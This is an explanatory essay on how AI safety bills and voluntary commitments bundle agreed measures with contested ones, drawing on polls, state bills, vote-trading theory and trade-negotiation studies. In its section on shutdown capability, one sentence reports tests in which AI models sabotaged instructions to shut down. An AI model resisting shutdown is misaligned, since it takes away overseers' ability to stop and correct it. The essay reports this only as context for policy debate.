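# Bundling Agreed and Contested Measures in AI Safety Laws and Voluntary Commitments

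## What is bundling, and which AI safety measures are agreed or contested?

Bundling means putting several separable measures in one bill, deal or pledge, so that decision-makers must accept or reject them all together. Legislators bundle measures in every field, and in recent years they have had to decide how much to bundle rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

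A state legislator might draft two such rules. One would require a developer to report to the state when its model causes or nearly causes a serious accident, and members of both parties like it. The other would make the developer pay for harm its model causes even if it had taken reasonable care, and the large AI companies and a committee chair oppose it. If the legislator puts both rules in one bill, members who want incident reporting must also vote for liability, which may help the liability rule pass or may defeat both. If the legislator files two bills, the reporting rule probably passes, and the liability rule needs its own majority.

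### The forms it takes

An omnibus bill joins many measures, often from different policy areas, in one text. A rider is a provision that its backers attach to a bill on another subject so that both pass together. They usually choose a must-pass bill, which legislators feel unable to let fail, such as the annual US defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). StateScoop reported that President Donald Trump, urging Congress to override state AI laws, said, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill".

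A sweetener is a provision that wins the votes of people who dislike the rest of a package, while a poison pill makes the package unacceptable to people who would otherwise support it. The same clause can be both, to different people. In 2025 a federal budget bill contained a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which appealed to those who wanted a single national standard. But when Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,022 voters for *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws*, 52% said the ban made them less likely to support the bill and 15% said more likely. The size of that gap deserves little weight, because people are not very good at judging how one clause would change their view of a huge bill.

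In a package deal, negotiators settle several issues together and each side gives way on something. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, has this shape. It pairs safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. (Preemption is a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject.)

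Companies also bundle measures in their voluntary commitments. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 combine in a single agreement risk assessment, a published safety framework and a promise to withhold models with unacceptable risks.

### Agreement among whom?

A consensus measure is one that most of the actors whose agreement a package needs would accept on its own. A contested measure is one that at least one veto player (an actor able to block adoption, such as a governor or a legislative chamber) opposes on its own. A rule that every legislator likes but the governor opposes meets both definitions. Because it still fails, it counts as contested for the purpose of getting a law adopted.

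A poll alone cannot show that a measure is agreed. Outside audits, in which an independent evaluator checks a developer's model or safety procedures, are a good test case because researchers have asked several of the relevant groups about them.

US polls show broad support for outside review of AI systems and for publishing safety-test results. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 US adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 89% wanted companies to publish their safety-test results. Verasight reported only levels of support and opposition on these items, with no undecided share, which probably raises the figures. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that 78% favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and order fixes, including 82% of Republicans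 and 78% of Democrats.

Expert opinion is harder to summarise. The early reference point is *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (Schuett et al., 2023), a survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories working toward artificial general intelligence should commission third-party audits. On average, respondents from these laboratories agreed with the listed practices more than respondents from academia or civil society did. The survey was about what laboratories should do, not what the law should require of them.

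Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) came closer to the legal question in a later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk, from disruption of critical sectors to harmful bias. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% thought outside audits before release would help, and 70% to 91% thought incident reporting would. But the answers rested on the assumption that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw it. Only 7.9% of the experts came from industry.

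Experts reached a different answer without that assumption. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), 24 US experts rated the desirability and feasibility of eleven categories of policy over three rounds in January and February 2025. They rated voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors among the least. They also grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. The panel was small, and it met before the events of 2026 made the White House more worried about frontier models. Other experts have since leaned towards mandatory measures. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they held that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement.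 The findings of Uuk and colleagues and of Romanosky and colleagues are still compatible, because an audit rule may work well once in force but be unlikely to be adopted.

Companies alone can veto what goes into their own pledges, but they can only lobby legislators over a statute. The first version of New York's frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, required audits, and legislators removed the requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. California's legislators added an audit requirement to their 2025 bill, S.B. 53, in July and removed it before the final text. Illinois kept its audit requirement. The measure was therefore contested in two of the three states, even though nine in ten Americans support it.

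Voters and lawmakers also differ in how much they divide by party. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, the largest gap between Democrats and Republicans on any measure was 11 points, on export controls. Support for mandatory safety testing before release was 72% in both parties. State legislators have moved apart, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 legislative offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, with a response rate of about 2%, and studied four enactments in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad early support in both parties, which narrowed as lobbying became better organised and debate turned to stronger policy tools.

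### What the frontier AI rules have in common

Another way to find the agreed measures is to look at what lawmakers and companies have actually written down. CSIS compared nine texts as they stood up to June 2026: six state bills (two from California and one each from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts), the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the Seoul commitments, and a framework that the developer Anthropic proposed to legislators. Four measures recur in all of them:

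- a safety framework, meaning a written protocol for handling a set of severe harms, which the developer keeps up to date
- publication of that framework, often with redactions
- assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities
- steps to reduce the risks that the assessment turns up

Security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the numerical values that determine its behaviour) from theft, appear in every text compared except Anthropic's proposal. Whistleblower protection is missing only from the Seoul commitments and RAISE, though an early version of RAISE included it.

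Incident reporting, the easy rule in the example above, is not among the four. Most of the texts include it, but they differ on its terms. New York set a 72-hour deadline. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The Michigan bill would let the developer decide whether to report at all.

The EU and California also differ on which models and developers they cover. The EU's heaviest duties start with models trained using 10²⁵ computing operations, and its AI Office can add individual smaller models. California covers models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The four agreed measures may become contested if a legislator defines broadly who must comply with them.

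The nine texts are also weaker evidence of agreement than nine independent endorsements would be. The same few companies, academics and advocacy groups took part in most of the negotiations, as CSIS points out, and the drafters borrowed from one another. The leading developers were already doing much of what the four measures require, so the list partly reflects what was easy for industry to accept. CSIS describes the result as a minimum common denominator.

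### The measures that stay in dispute

Five proposals keep causing trouble. Four of them would add to developers' duties, and the fifth, preemption, would take power from the states.

**Liability.** The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wants strict liability for the most advanced systems, meaning that the developer pays whether or not it was careless. It argues that nobody can anticipate the risks of such systems, so reasonable care cannot remove them. For advanced systems below that level, it wants courts to presume negligence unless the developer proves otherwise. Bills in Maryland and Michigan in the 2026 session would hold developers liable on more familiar grounds, namely design defects and failures to warn, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. By contrast, Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) reports that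 legislatures are trying out legal defences against liability to encourage AI development.

In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 59% said people should be able to hold AI companies liable for harm, and 20% said Congress should protect the companies. The advocacy group's wording helped raise support for liability, though, because its example of a harm that Congress might excuse was helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

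Supporters of **mandatory outside audits** say that companies should not evaluate their own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites research from several industries in which auditing made an organisation's claims more credible than self-reporting did. In the European negotiations, industry complained that the audit duty went beyond what the AI Act required. Audits are also difficult in practice because the field of qualified evaluators is young. The EU code exempts a developer from the duty if it cannot find adequate experts, and CSIS fears that putting legal duties on evaluators, as Illinois does, may drive small independent groups away.

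**Pre-release approval** can mean a government power to stop a release, or a legal duty on the developer to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Eighty percent of Verasight's respondents would give the federal government power to block a system found to pose a risk. The argument for approval grew stronger in April 2026, when Anthropic chose to keep its Mythos model from general release because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Another company might have decided differently. The executive order that followed in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme. Opponents call approval rules burdensome and too prescriptive, and New York dropped a duty of this kind from RAISE. Another objection is that a one-time approval does not cover what happens after release.

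**Shutdown capability** shows the widest gap between voters and lawmakers of any measure. The AI Policy Institute found 86% agreement that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and it cites controlled tests in which models sabotaged instructions to shut down. Yet CSIS found no shutdown duty in any of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. The one bill that had it, California's S.B. 1047, would have extended the duty to copies and lightly modified versions of a model. That scope made it one of the most controversial parts of the bill, which the governor vetoed. The poll question specified no mechanism, so respondents were agreeing to a principle, while legislators had to vote on who must be able to shut down which systems.

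Trump argues that a single federal standard should preempt state AI laws because fifty sets of state rules would let China catch up. Hayden (2026) recounts in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that the White House has also pointed to the danger of particular state laws, including RAISE. Defenders of the states answer that Congress has passed no frontier AI law, so preemption without one would leave a gap. CSIS adds that the state laws passed so far largely fit the administration's stated security aims.

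Polls on preemption can support almost anyone, because so much turns on the wording:

| Pollster and date | Choice put to respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Bar states from regulating AI, let them act until Congress does, or let them set their own rules | 16% bar, 50% until Congress acts, 20% own rules, 14% unsure |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Support or oppose the federal government blocking state AI laws | 31% support, 40% oppose, 30% unsure |
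| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Whether federal or state government should take the lead | 52% federal, 15% state, 33% unsure |

YouGov (2026), which gave respondents no middle option, found nearly twice as much support for blocking state laws as the AI Policy Institute did. Most respondents in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) preferred that the federal government take the lead, which is compatible with wanting states to act in the meantime.

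### Judging whether a bundle worked

A package can be judged on its adoption, strength and durability, and it can do well on one and badly on another. Adoption is whether the package passes, or whether companies sign it. Strength is what the final text requires. California and Illinois have both approved frontier AI bills, but Illinois requires an outside audit, while California asks developers only to disclose whether they used one. Durability is whether the rules stay in force. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety lasted until Trump revoked it in January 2025, although most state bills still use its computing threshold.

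These outcomes are hard to explain because nobody ever observes the same bill both bundled and split, in the same session, before the same governor. Comparing broad bills with narrow ones can mislead, because sponsors choose what to bundle with the likely result in mind. A sponsor who doubts that a liability rule can pass alone may tie it to something popular. If many sponsors do this, bundles will contain the measures that are hardest to pass and will often fail, even if bundling improves those measures' chances. Sponsors with votes to spare may also write broad bills, which would make bundling look more effective than it is.

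A bill's classification as broad or narrow can change as it moves through the legislature. RAISE began with an audit duty and a ban on deploying high-risk models but became law in December 2025 without either, so it counts as a broad bill that passed if classified by its first draft, and as a narrow one if classified by the signed text. The cases are also not independent. CSIS suggests that New York and Massachusetts moved quickly toward the milder text of S.B. 53 once California had settled on it.

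Some evidence partly avoids this problem. A separate vote, through an amendment to strike one part or a division of the bill, shows how legislators stand on that part alone. The Senate held one in July 2025 when it removed the ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. Survey researchers can go further by writing hypothetical proposals and varying their features. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between pairs of proposals that could differ in purpose (safety or innovation), developer (governments or technology firms) and scope (national or international). This design can isolate the effect of one feature on public support, but the respondents don't have the power to block a law.

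## When can a package pass although its parts would fail?

A package can pass even if some or all of its parts would fail alone. Legislators weigh its total effect on them, so someone who mildly dislikes one measure but badly wants another will vote for both. Economists and political scientists call this logrolling, or trading votes so that each side supports a measure it dislikes in return for one it wants more. Scholars of diplomacy study a similar practice called issue linkage, in which negotiators make agreement on one issue conditional on agreement on another.

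### Trading votes

Buchanan and Tullock (1962) give the classic account in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. They start from the defect that ordinary majority voting gives a person who passionately opposes a measure no more weight than a person who slightly favours it. If the two could trade, both would gain, because the opponent could offer a vote on another question that the supporter cares about more. Trading therefore changes a result only when the minority feels more strongly than the majority, and strongly enough to give up votes elsewhere.

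Their main example is a township of 100 farmers. Each local road serves four or five farms, the farmers vote on each repair separately, and all 100 share the cost. If the farmers don't trade votes, no road gets repaired, since about 95 of them would be paying for a road they don't use. So the farmers on one road promise to vote for repairs to other roads until they have 51 votes for their own. The roads then get repaired, but to a higher and more expensive standard than makes sense even for the people who live along them. Each bargain needs only 51 votes, so the farmers in it ignore the cost to the other 49, and every farmer is left out of some bargains.

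The same problem appears with three voters and two measures. The numbers below show how much better or worse off each measure would make each voter.

| | A | B | C | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure M | +3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | Fails 1–2 |
| Measure N | −1 | +3 | −3 | −1 | Fails 1–2 |
| M and N together | +2 | +2 | −6 | −2 | Passes 2–1 |

Both measures would fail alone but pass together. They also do more harm than good, at least if a point is worth the same to each voter, which is a big assumption.

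Suppose A and C make the same kind of deal at B's expense on two other measures, and B and C do the same at A's expense on two more. Each voter gains 2 from each of two deals and loses 6 from the third, ending up 2 points worse off than if nobody had traded. Refusing to trade doesn't help, because if A refuses, B and C still make their deal and A loses 6 instead of 2.

William Riker and Steven Brams described this result in 1973 and called it the paradox of vote trading. Buchanan and Tullock had attributed the problem to a rule that lets majorities make minorities worse off without compensating them. But Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found that a paradox of this kind also occurs when adoption requires unanimous consent.

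Trades like these are unstable too. Once A has the package, A would rather have M alone, and C would rather lose 3 than 6, so both would vote to strike N. But M alone loses to doing nothing, and doing nothing loses to the package, so the majorities form a cycle. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, proved that any preferences that make vote trading possible also produce a majority cycle. In the township, the 49 excluded farmers could break up a coalition of 51 by promising two of its members very good roads. A logrolled bill is therefore safe only while somebody can prevent separate votes on its parts.

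### Tying an agreed measure to a contested one

In a logroll, each side brings a measure that the other doesn't want. Sponsors of AI safety bills often have a different problem, because nearly everyone already wants one of the measures. Suppose the agreed measure, X, is incident reporting and the contested one, Y, is strict liability.

| | A | B | C | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, incident reporting | +2 | +2 | +2 | +6 | Passes 3–0 |
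| Y, strict liability | +3 | −1 | −4 | −2 | Fails 1–2 |
| X and Y together | +5 | +1 | −2 | +4 | Passes 2–1 |

B casts the deciding vote. B likes X more than B dislikes Y, so the package is worth +1 to B and passes. If B valued Y at −3 instead, the package would be worth −1 to B and would fail 1–2. X would then fail too, although all three voters wanted it.

Even in the version that passes, B and C both prefer X alone, so they would vote to strike Y if given the chance. There is no cycle this time, because X alone beats the package, Y alone and doing nothing. The package can win only if the sponsor, or whoever controls the agenda, makes the final vote a choice between the whole package and nothing. The Senate's separate vote on the ban on state AI laws gave the ban's opponents a chance to strike it.

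Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, drew a similar distinction in diplomacy. They argued that in most of the well-publicised cases, countries proposed linkage to extend their bargaining power from one area to another. A second motive, which they took from the economics of exchange, is that both countries may gain if each gives way on the issue it cares less about. The deal over M and N is an exchange in this sense, even though it leaves C worse off. Attaching Y to X is a use of bargaining power, since all B gets for accepting liability is a reporting rule that would have passed anyway.

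A majority is also not enough if C can veto the package, because it is worth −2 to C, who will block it. The sponsor might then add something C wants, perhaps a legal defence for companies that follow the reporting rules. If that defence is worth −1 to A, nothing to B and +3 to C, the three-part package is worth +4 to A, +1 to B and +1 to C, so all three accept it.

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) analyses how adding an issue can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy a zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Here Y destroyed the zone that existed for X, and the sweetener restored it. A sponsor could also have restored it by removing Y.

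### Why the threat to withhold the agreed part must be believable

So far B has compared the package with nothing at all. In practice a popular measure tends to come back. Let x and y be the values of X and Y to B, and let p be the chance that X would pass on its own later if the package fails. Accepting the package gives B x + y, and rejecting it gives B an expected px. So B accepts only if

x + y > px, which is the same as y > −(1 − p)x.

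Take x = 2 and y = −1 as before. If p is 0.8, the right-hand side is −0.4, and B refuses because −1 is lower than that. If p is 0.2, the right-hand side is −1.6 and B accepts. B switches at p = 0.5. (If B also minds waiting for X, the switch comes at a somewhat higher p.)

These cases differ only in how confident B is of getting X without Y. A sponsor who wants to use X to get Y passed must therefore convince B that X will not pass later if the package fails.

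A threat to drop X if the package fails is hard to make believable when X is a consensus measure. After a defeat, the sponsor has good reason to bring X back alone, and B knows it. Even if the sponsor refuses, another member can file the same text and take the credit. The threat is more believable late in a session, when there is no time for a second bill, or when a party leader who controls the agenda cares little about X. It is also more believable if the sponsor would rather have nothing than X alone. Some advocates take that view of light disclosure rules because they think a weak law lets legislators feel they have dealt with the problem.

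### The sponsor's choice

The sponsor faces a different calculation from B's. Let Vx and Vy be the values of the two measures to the sponsor. Let p now be the chance that X passes as a separate bill, r the chance that Y does, and q the chance that the package does. A sponsor who wants the highest expected value should bundle if

q(Vx + Vy) > pVx + rVy.

Suppose incident reporting has an 80% chance of passing alone, liability has a 10% chance, and a package of both has a 30% chance. If incident reporting is worth 4 to the sponsor and liability is worth V, bundling has an expected value of 0.3 × (4 + V) and splitting has an expected value of 3.2 + 0.1V. The two are equal when V is 10, so with these odds the sponsor should bundle only if liability is worth more than two and a half times as much as incident reporting.

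Two advocates can therefore agree on all the odds and still disagree about strategy. Suppose one thinks that reporting rules mostly produce paperwork and that only liability will change how developers behave, and so values Y at 16. For this advocate, bundling is worth 6.0 and splitting is worth 4.8. The other values both measures at 4, so bundling is worth 2.4 and splitting is worth 3.6. Each may suspect the other of misreading the legislature, but more vote-counting would not settle the argument, because the two disagree about what the measures would achieve.

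The answer also depends heavily on q, the package's chance of passing, which is the number sponsors know least about. The break-even value of Y is 10 if q is 30%, but 24 if q is 20% and about 5.3 if q is 40%. At the start of a session, few people can tell a bill with a 20% chance from one with a 40% chance. It is also easy to be too hopeful about the votes of people like B, since people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

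The inequality leaves out what happens after a defeat. Suppose that X has an even chance of passing later if the package fails. The expected value of bundling then rises by 0.7 × 0.5 × 4, or 1.4 points, and the break-even value of Y falls from 10 to 3. But B can see the same second chance, and at even odds B no longer has a reason to prefer the package. The chance of passing X later therefore makes defeat less damaging to the sponsor but also more likely, so sponsors who count on that chance should also lower their estimate of q.

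The formula also assumes that the values of X and Y can be added, but a liability rule may be worth more if courts can use incident reports as evidence. It assumes that r is fixed too, but passing X first could raise or lower Y's chances.

### Killer amendments

Opponents can bundle as well, by adding a clause that divides a bill's supporters. Political scientists call this a killer amendment, and it is a kind of poison pill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, give three conditions for one. A majority must prefer the original bill to current law, a majority must prefer the amended bill to the original, and a majority must prefer current law to the amended bill. Three legislators are enough to produce this:

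| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | Original bill | Current law | Amended bill |
| Legislator 2 | Amended bill | Original bill | Current law |
| Legislator 3 | Current law | Amended bill | Original bill |

Legislator 3, who wants no bill, proposes the amendment. Legislator 2 likes it and helps pass it. Then Legislators 1 and 3 vote down the amended bill, and Legislator 2 gets the worst outcome.

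Legislator 2 could have prevented this by voting against the amendment despite liking it, which political scientists call sophisticated voting. This defence should always work if legislators know one another's preferences, and they often do. James Enelow, who with David Koehler was among the first to model such amendments, thought members of Congress would usually agree on which ones were killers.

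The defence fails when legislators can't justify the vote to their constituents. Before Finocchiaro and Jenkins, scholars had identified five amendments in the history of Congress that had probably killed a bill, and all five concerned race. The best known is the Powell Amendment of 1956, which would have denied federal money for building schools to states that did not comply with the Supreme Court's ruling against segregation. Northern supporters of the bill could hardly vote against the amendment, and Southern Democrats would not vote for a bill that contained it. Some scholars doubt that the bill had enough Southern votes to pass without the amendment, but party vote counts found later suggest that it did.

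Finocchiaro and Jenkins then searched systematically for amendments that had killed bills. Between 1953 and 2004 the House defeated 134 measures on recorded final votes, and in 26 of those cases it had first adopted an amendment by a recorded vote. They cut the list to eight by comparing who voted which way at each stage. After reading about those eight, they judged that five were likely killers, including the Powell Amendment. Wilkerson (1999), in *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, examined 76 amendments from the mid-1990s that members had described as killers and could not attribute any bill's defeat to them.

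Killer amendments are therefore rare on the floor of Congress, but this is only partly reassuring for sponsors of broad bills. Party leaders may withdraw a bill when they expect a killer amendment, as Finocchiaro and Jenkins acknowledge, and then no vote appears in the records. More importantly, a bill's supporters can vote down an amendment that would sink it, but they may never get a separate vote on a clause that the sponsor wrote into the first draft.

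The research also helps distinguish additions that change how strict a bill is from additions that raise a new issue. If everyone votes sincerely and the only question is how much to regulate, a killer amendment can't pass, because the majority that likes the bill will reject a version it finds too strict. To pass, the amendment has to raise a second issue that divides people differently. Tightening the audit duty in an AI safety bill mostly makes the bill stricter, and the bill may simply lose votes. Adding preemption brings in federalism, which can split people who agree about audits.

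The one exception is that opponents of any regulation can vote for a stricter version of a bill, alongside its real supporters, hoping that centrists will then reject it. Earlier research found little sign that this happens often in Congress.

### Tests in international negotiations

The best tests of the theory come from diplomacy, where researchers can compare many negotiations with and without linkage. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis, 2001) studied US attempts to open the farm markets of Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999. Powerful farm lobbies in both places strongly opposed opening them, so agriculture was about as contested as trade issues get, but many manufacturers wanted a general trade deal.

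Davis divided the negotiations into 267 cases, each about one product or group of products, and recorded whether each ended in major, minor or no liberalisation. Linkage ran from 0, for talks about farm goods only, to 3, for an all-or-nothing package that included industry. Davis then used a statistical model to estimate the effect of linkage, holding constant factors such as US threats, economic growth and budget pressure.

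For Japan, moving from no linkage to the strongest linkage raised the chance of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points, plus or minus 11. Moving from no US threat to the most severe threat raised it by 38 points. A ruling that Japan had broken trade rules raised it from 28% to 93%, about as large an effect as linkage. Linkage also made liberalisation more likely in the EU, where such rulings had no significant effect.

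Past trade talks suggest why the strength of the link between a package's parts matters. Governments described the Tokyo Round of world trade talks (1973–79) as a single undertaking, but it ended in ten agreements that countries could join or refuse one by one. The Uruguay Round (1986–94) tied its subjects together more tightly. Latin American governments walked out in 1990 and said they would negotiate nothing without a serious farm deal, and a year later the head of the trade organisation put all the subjects into one draft text. Japan's exporters endorsed the whole draft and pressed their government to make concessions on agriculture. Japan then ended its ban on rice imports. At regional talks in 1998, where each country could choose which sectors to open, Japan refused even a small concession on fish, and its business groups said little.

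*International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004), the published version of this research, stresses that institutions make linkage more effective by making it credible. This fits the condition on B's vote, because linkage works when p is low. Unlike in the three-voter example, however, B's values were not fixed. Once exporters believed they would lose their own gains, they lobbied, which made it politically easier to give way.

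The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Davis measured linkage by negotiating forum, and nearly all the top scores went to the Uruguay Round. About 21 of the Japanese cases came from that negotiation, so they are not 21 independent tests, and anything else that was special about it could account for part of the result. Japan's government also approved a spending package for rural areas when it ratified the deal, which must have softened the opposition.

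Linkage can also look more successful than it is if researchers study only the deals that governments signed. To avoid this problem, Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, studied both failed and successful negotiations over European military alliances. Poast tested whether an offer of trade cooperation made an alliance more likely by matching talks that included such an offer with otherwise similar talks that did not. According to Poast's doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, the offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points in talks from 1860 to 1945.

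That estimate rests on very few offers. Of 308 alliance negotiations between 1815 and 1945, 127 failed, and only 12 included an offer of trade cooperation. Historians may also have left some offers out of their accounts of failed talks. After allowing for that, Poast put the largest possible effect at 23 points. Before 1860, when few governments saw much value in free trade, a trade offer was associated with an estimated 51-point lower chance of agreement. The early sample is even smaller, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it makes sense that adding an offer helps only if the other side wants what is offered.

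Poast's cases resemble AI packages in which a sponsor adds a provision to win over a reluctant party who could block the deal. Davis's cases are closer to packages that tie a contested measure to a widely supported one, since negotiators held back an industrial deal until governments made concessions on farming. Neither set of cases is much help in estimating how large the effect of bundling would be in a state legislature, where any member can file the popular half as a separate bill.

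### What a larger package costs

Adding a measure to a package also brings in that measure's opponents. A company that does not object to incident reporting will still lobby against a bill that combines it with liability, and its lobbyists may then ask for changes to the reporting rule too. The same mechanism helped in the Uruguay Round, where a wider agenda brought in exporters. Whether it helps a given bill depends on who has more to gain or lose from the added measure and who is better organised. On AI liability, the companies are likely to be better organised than the people they might harm.

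Negotiators also find large packages harder to handle. Sebenius warned that unintended complexity, unforeseen connections between issues and the need for more information can upset a deal that looks good in theory. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that early linkage theorists drew attention to the extra burden of negotiating issues together. An AI bill, for instance, may have to use one definition of a frontier developer for its reporting, audit and liability rules. A compromise on who must file reports can then change who is liable for damages.

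Delay can cancel much of the gain from bundling. Davis's cases lasted from a few months to seven years, and the longest were in the Uruguay Round. American negotiators got Japan to end its beef quota through a single-issue trade complaint in 14 months. The beef talks in the Uruguay Round took more than seven years and produced a lower tariff. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the quota had already ended before the later deal. Still, seven years is a very long time in AI, and a reporting rule that waits for a compromise on liability has no effect until that compromise is reached.

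Finally, the parties may not keep the deal. If A votes for B's bill in March in return for B's vote in June, B can change sides in between. Buchanan and Tullock thought vote trading flourishes in small assemblies because members vote openly and have to deal with each other again, whereas a secret ballot makes it impossible to check who kept a promise. Putting both measures in one bill solves the timing problem because they pass together.

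A package doesn't protect its parts after it passes. Poast's dissertation found that vulnerable states caught between two rivals suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies when the alliance treaty included trade provisions. Trade gives each side something it can withdraw if the other cheats. A statute usually has no such safeguard. In the example with X and Y, B and C still prefer reporting without liability after the package passes, so they can repeal Y by two votes to one at the next session.

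## Do people support a policy more when it is packaged?

Packaging sometimes raises support. In survey experiments, mostly about climate policy, support rose when one part of a package offset the costs of another. Adding a measure that appealed mainly to one political side tended to lose supporters on the other side without winning many new ones. Adding a measure that nearly everyone likes raised support less than a sponsor might hope.

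### Packages whose costs cancel out

In *Policy bundling to overcome loss aversion* (2012), Milkman, Mazza and colleagues started from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. By one widely used estimate, a loss counts about 2.25 times as much. A bill that saves a forest but costs 100 jobs may therefore fail even if its benefits exceed its costs. They proposed pairing such a bill with one that makes the opposite trade:

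| | Jobs | Acres of forest |
|---|---|---|
| Bill 1: new parks in one community | −100 | +60,000 |
| Bill 2: logging in another community | +125 | −50,000 |
| Both bills together | +25 | +10,000 |

In the second study, 314 people in a university laboratory each read one of the three versions. The combined bill won 87% of votes, compared with 56% for Bill 1 and 45% for Bill 2. Participants also wrote down their reasoning, and two assistants who did not know the hypothesis coded it. Of those who read the combined bill, 31% mentioned losses, compared with 66% for Bill 1 and 56% for Bill 2. Readers of the combined bill also mentioned gains more often. The coders agreed only about three-quarters of the time, so the percentages for losses are rough.

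A group of perfectly consistent people could have voted in much the same way, so the votes alone do not show that loss aversion influenced the result. Someone who thinks a job is worth 700 acres of forest should reject Bill 1 and accept Bill 2, and someone who thinks it is worth 300 should do the reverse. Both should accept the combined bill, because it adds jobs and forest.

In their first study, Milkman and colleagues asked 168 people how many hours they would want their legislator to spend supporting or opposing a bill. On average, participants wanted 1 hour of support for Bill 1 and 31 hours of opposition to Bill 2. If they had judged the combined bill by adding up its parts, they would have wanted about 30 hours of opposition, but they wanted 24 hours of support. Individual answers varied enormously, but the combined bill got more support than the sum of its parts in all four pairs of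 bills they tested.

This applies only partly to AI safety bills. Milkman and colleagues distinguish their technique from the usual legislative practice of joining unrelated policies that different groups support. A bill that combines incident reporting with strict liability follows the usual practice, because reporting does nothing to reduce what liability costs a developer. An audit duty packaged with a cut in duplicate paperwork would be a closer match to their technique if the cut saved developers more than the audits cost. They left it to future research to test whether the technique works when the parts have entirely different kinds of costs and benefits.

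They also found that much of the effect remains when people see two bills together but vote on them separately. In an additional study, some participants saw two matched bills side by side and voted on each. Average support was 49%, close to the 53% for a combined bill and well above the 36% for bills that people saw alone. A sponsor could try this by presenting two matched AI bills at one hearing, so that one could still pass if the other failed. The researchers acknowledge that it may be hard to keep the two votes together in a real legislature.

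### Adding a benefit to make up for a cost

Most packages contain burdens that their other measures don't offset, and the sponsor hopes people will accept these to get something else in the package. Researchers often study this trade-off with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one changes the chance that people choose a proposal.

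*The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* (Fesenfeld, 2022) reports an experiment with 9,115 people in the United States and Germany. The proposals aimed to reduce meat eating or the use of fossil-fuel cars. They drew on four measures: subsidies for low-emission products, standards for producers, taxes, and restrictions such as meat-free days in public cafeterias. Everyone compared single measures, and a randomly chosen third also compared packages of all four.

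A high fuel tax lowered the chance that people chose a package by 8.9 percentage points in Germany and 18.2 in the US. Strong subsidies raised it by 14.1 points in Germany and 7.8 in the US. German respondents chose a package with a high fuel tax 59% of the time if it also had strong subsidies and producer standards and put no limits on driving in city centres. They chose it 30% of the time if it had nothing to offset the tax. The tax was harder to offset in the US, where subsidies and high producer standards together added about 12 points, less than the 18.2 lost to the tax.

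These figures show how often respondents chose a package over a rival package. They don't show that 59% of Germans would prefer the tax package to current law, because respondents had to pick one of the two proposals.

Packaging also had tiny effects on how restrictive and effective people thought the measures would be. On a seven-point scale, people rated packages as more restrictive of their lives than single measures, by 0.13 points in Germany and 0.16 in the US. Germans also rated packages 0.12 points more effective, while the American difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

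Each measure had a smaller effect on people's choices inside a package than alone. In the US, for instance, a large tax reduced support for a proposal by 27.2 points by itself but by 18.2 in a package. Some of this drop would happen anyway, since each measure decides fewer choices when three others vary too. But the popular measures lost more of their influence than the costly ones, which suggests that people facing a complicated package concentrate on the parts they dislike. Fesenfeld therefore advises policymakers to emphasise the benefits.

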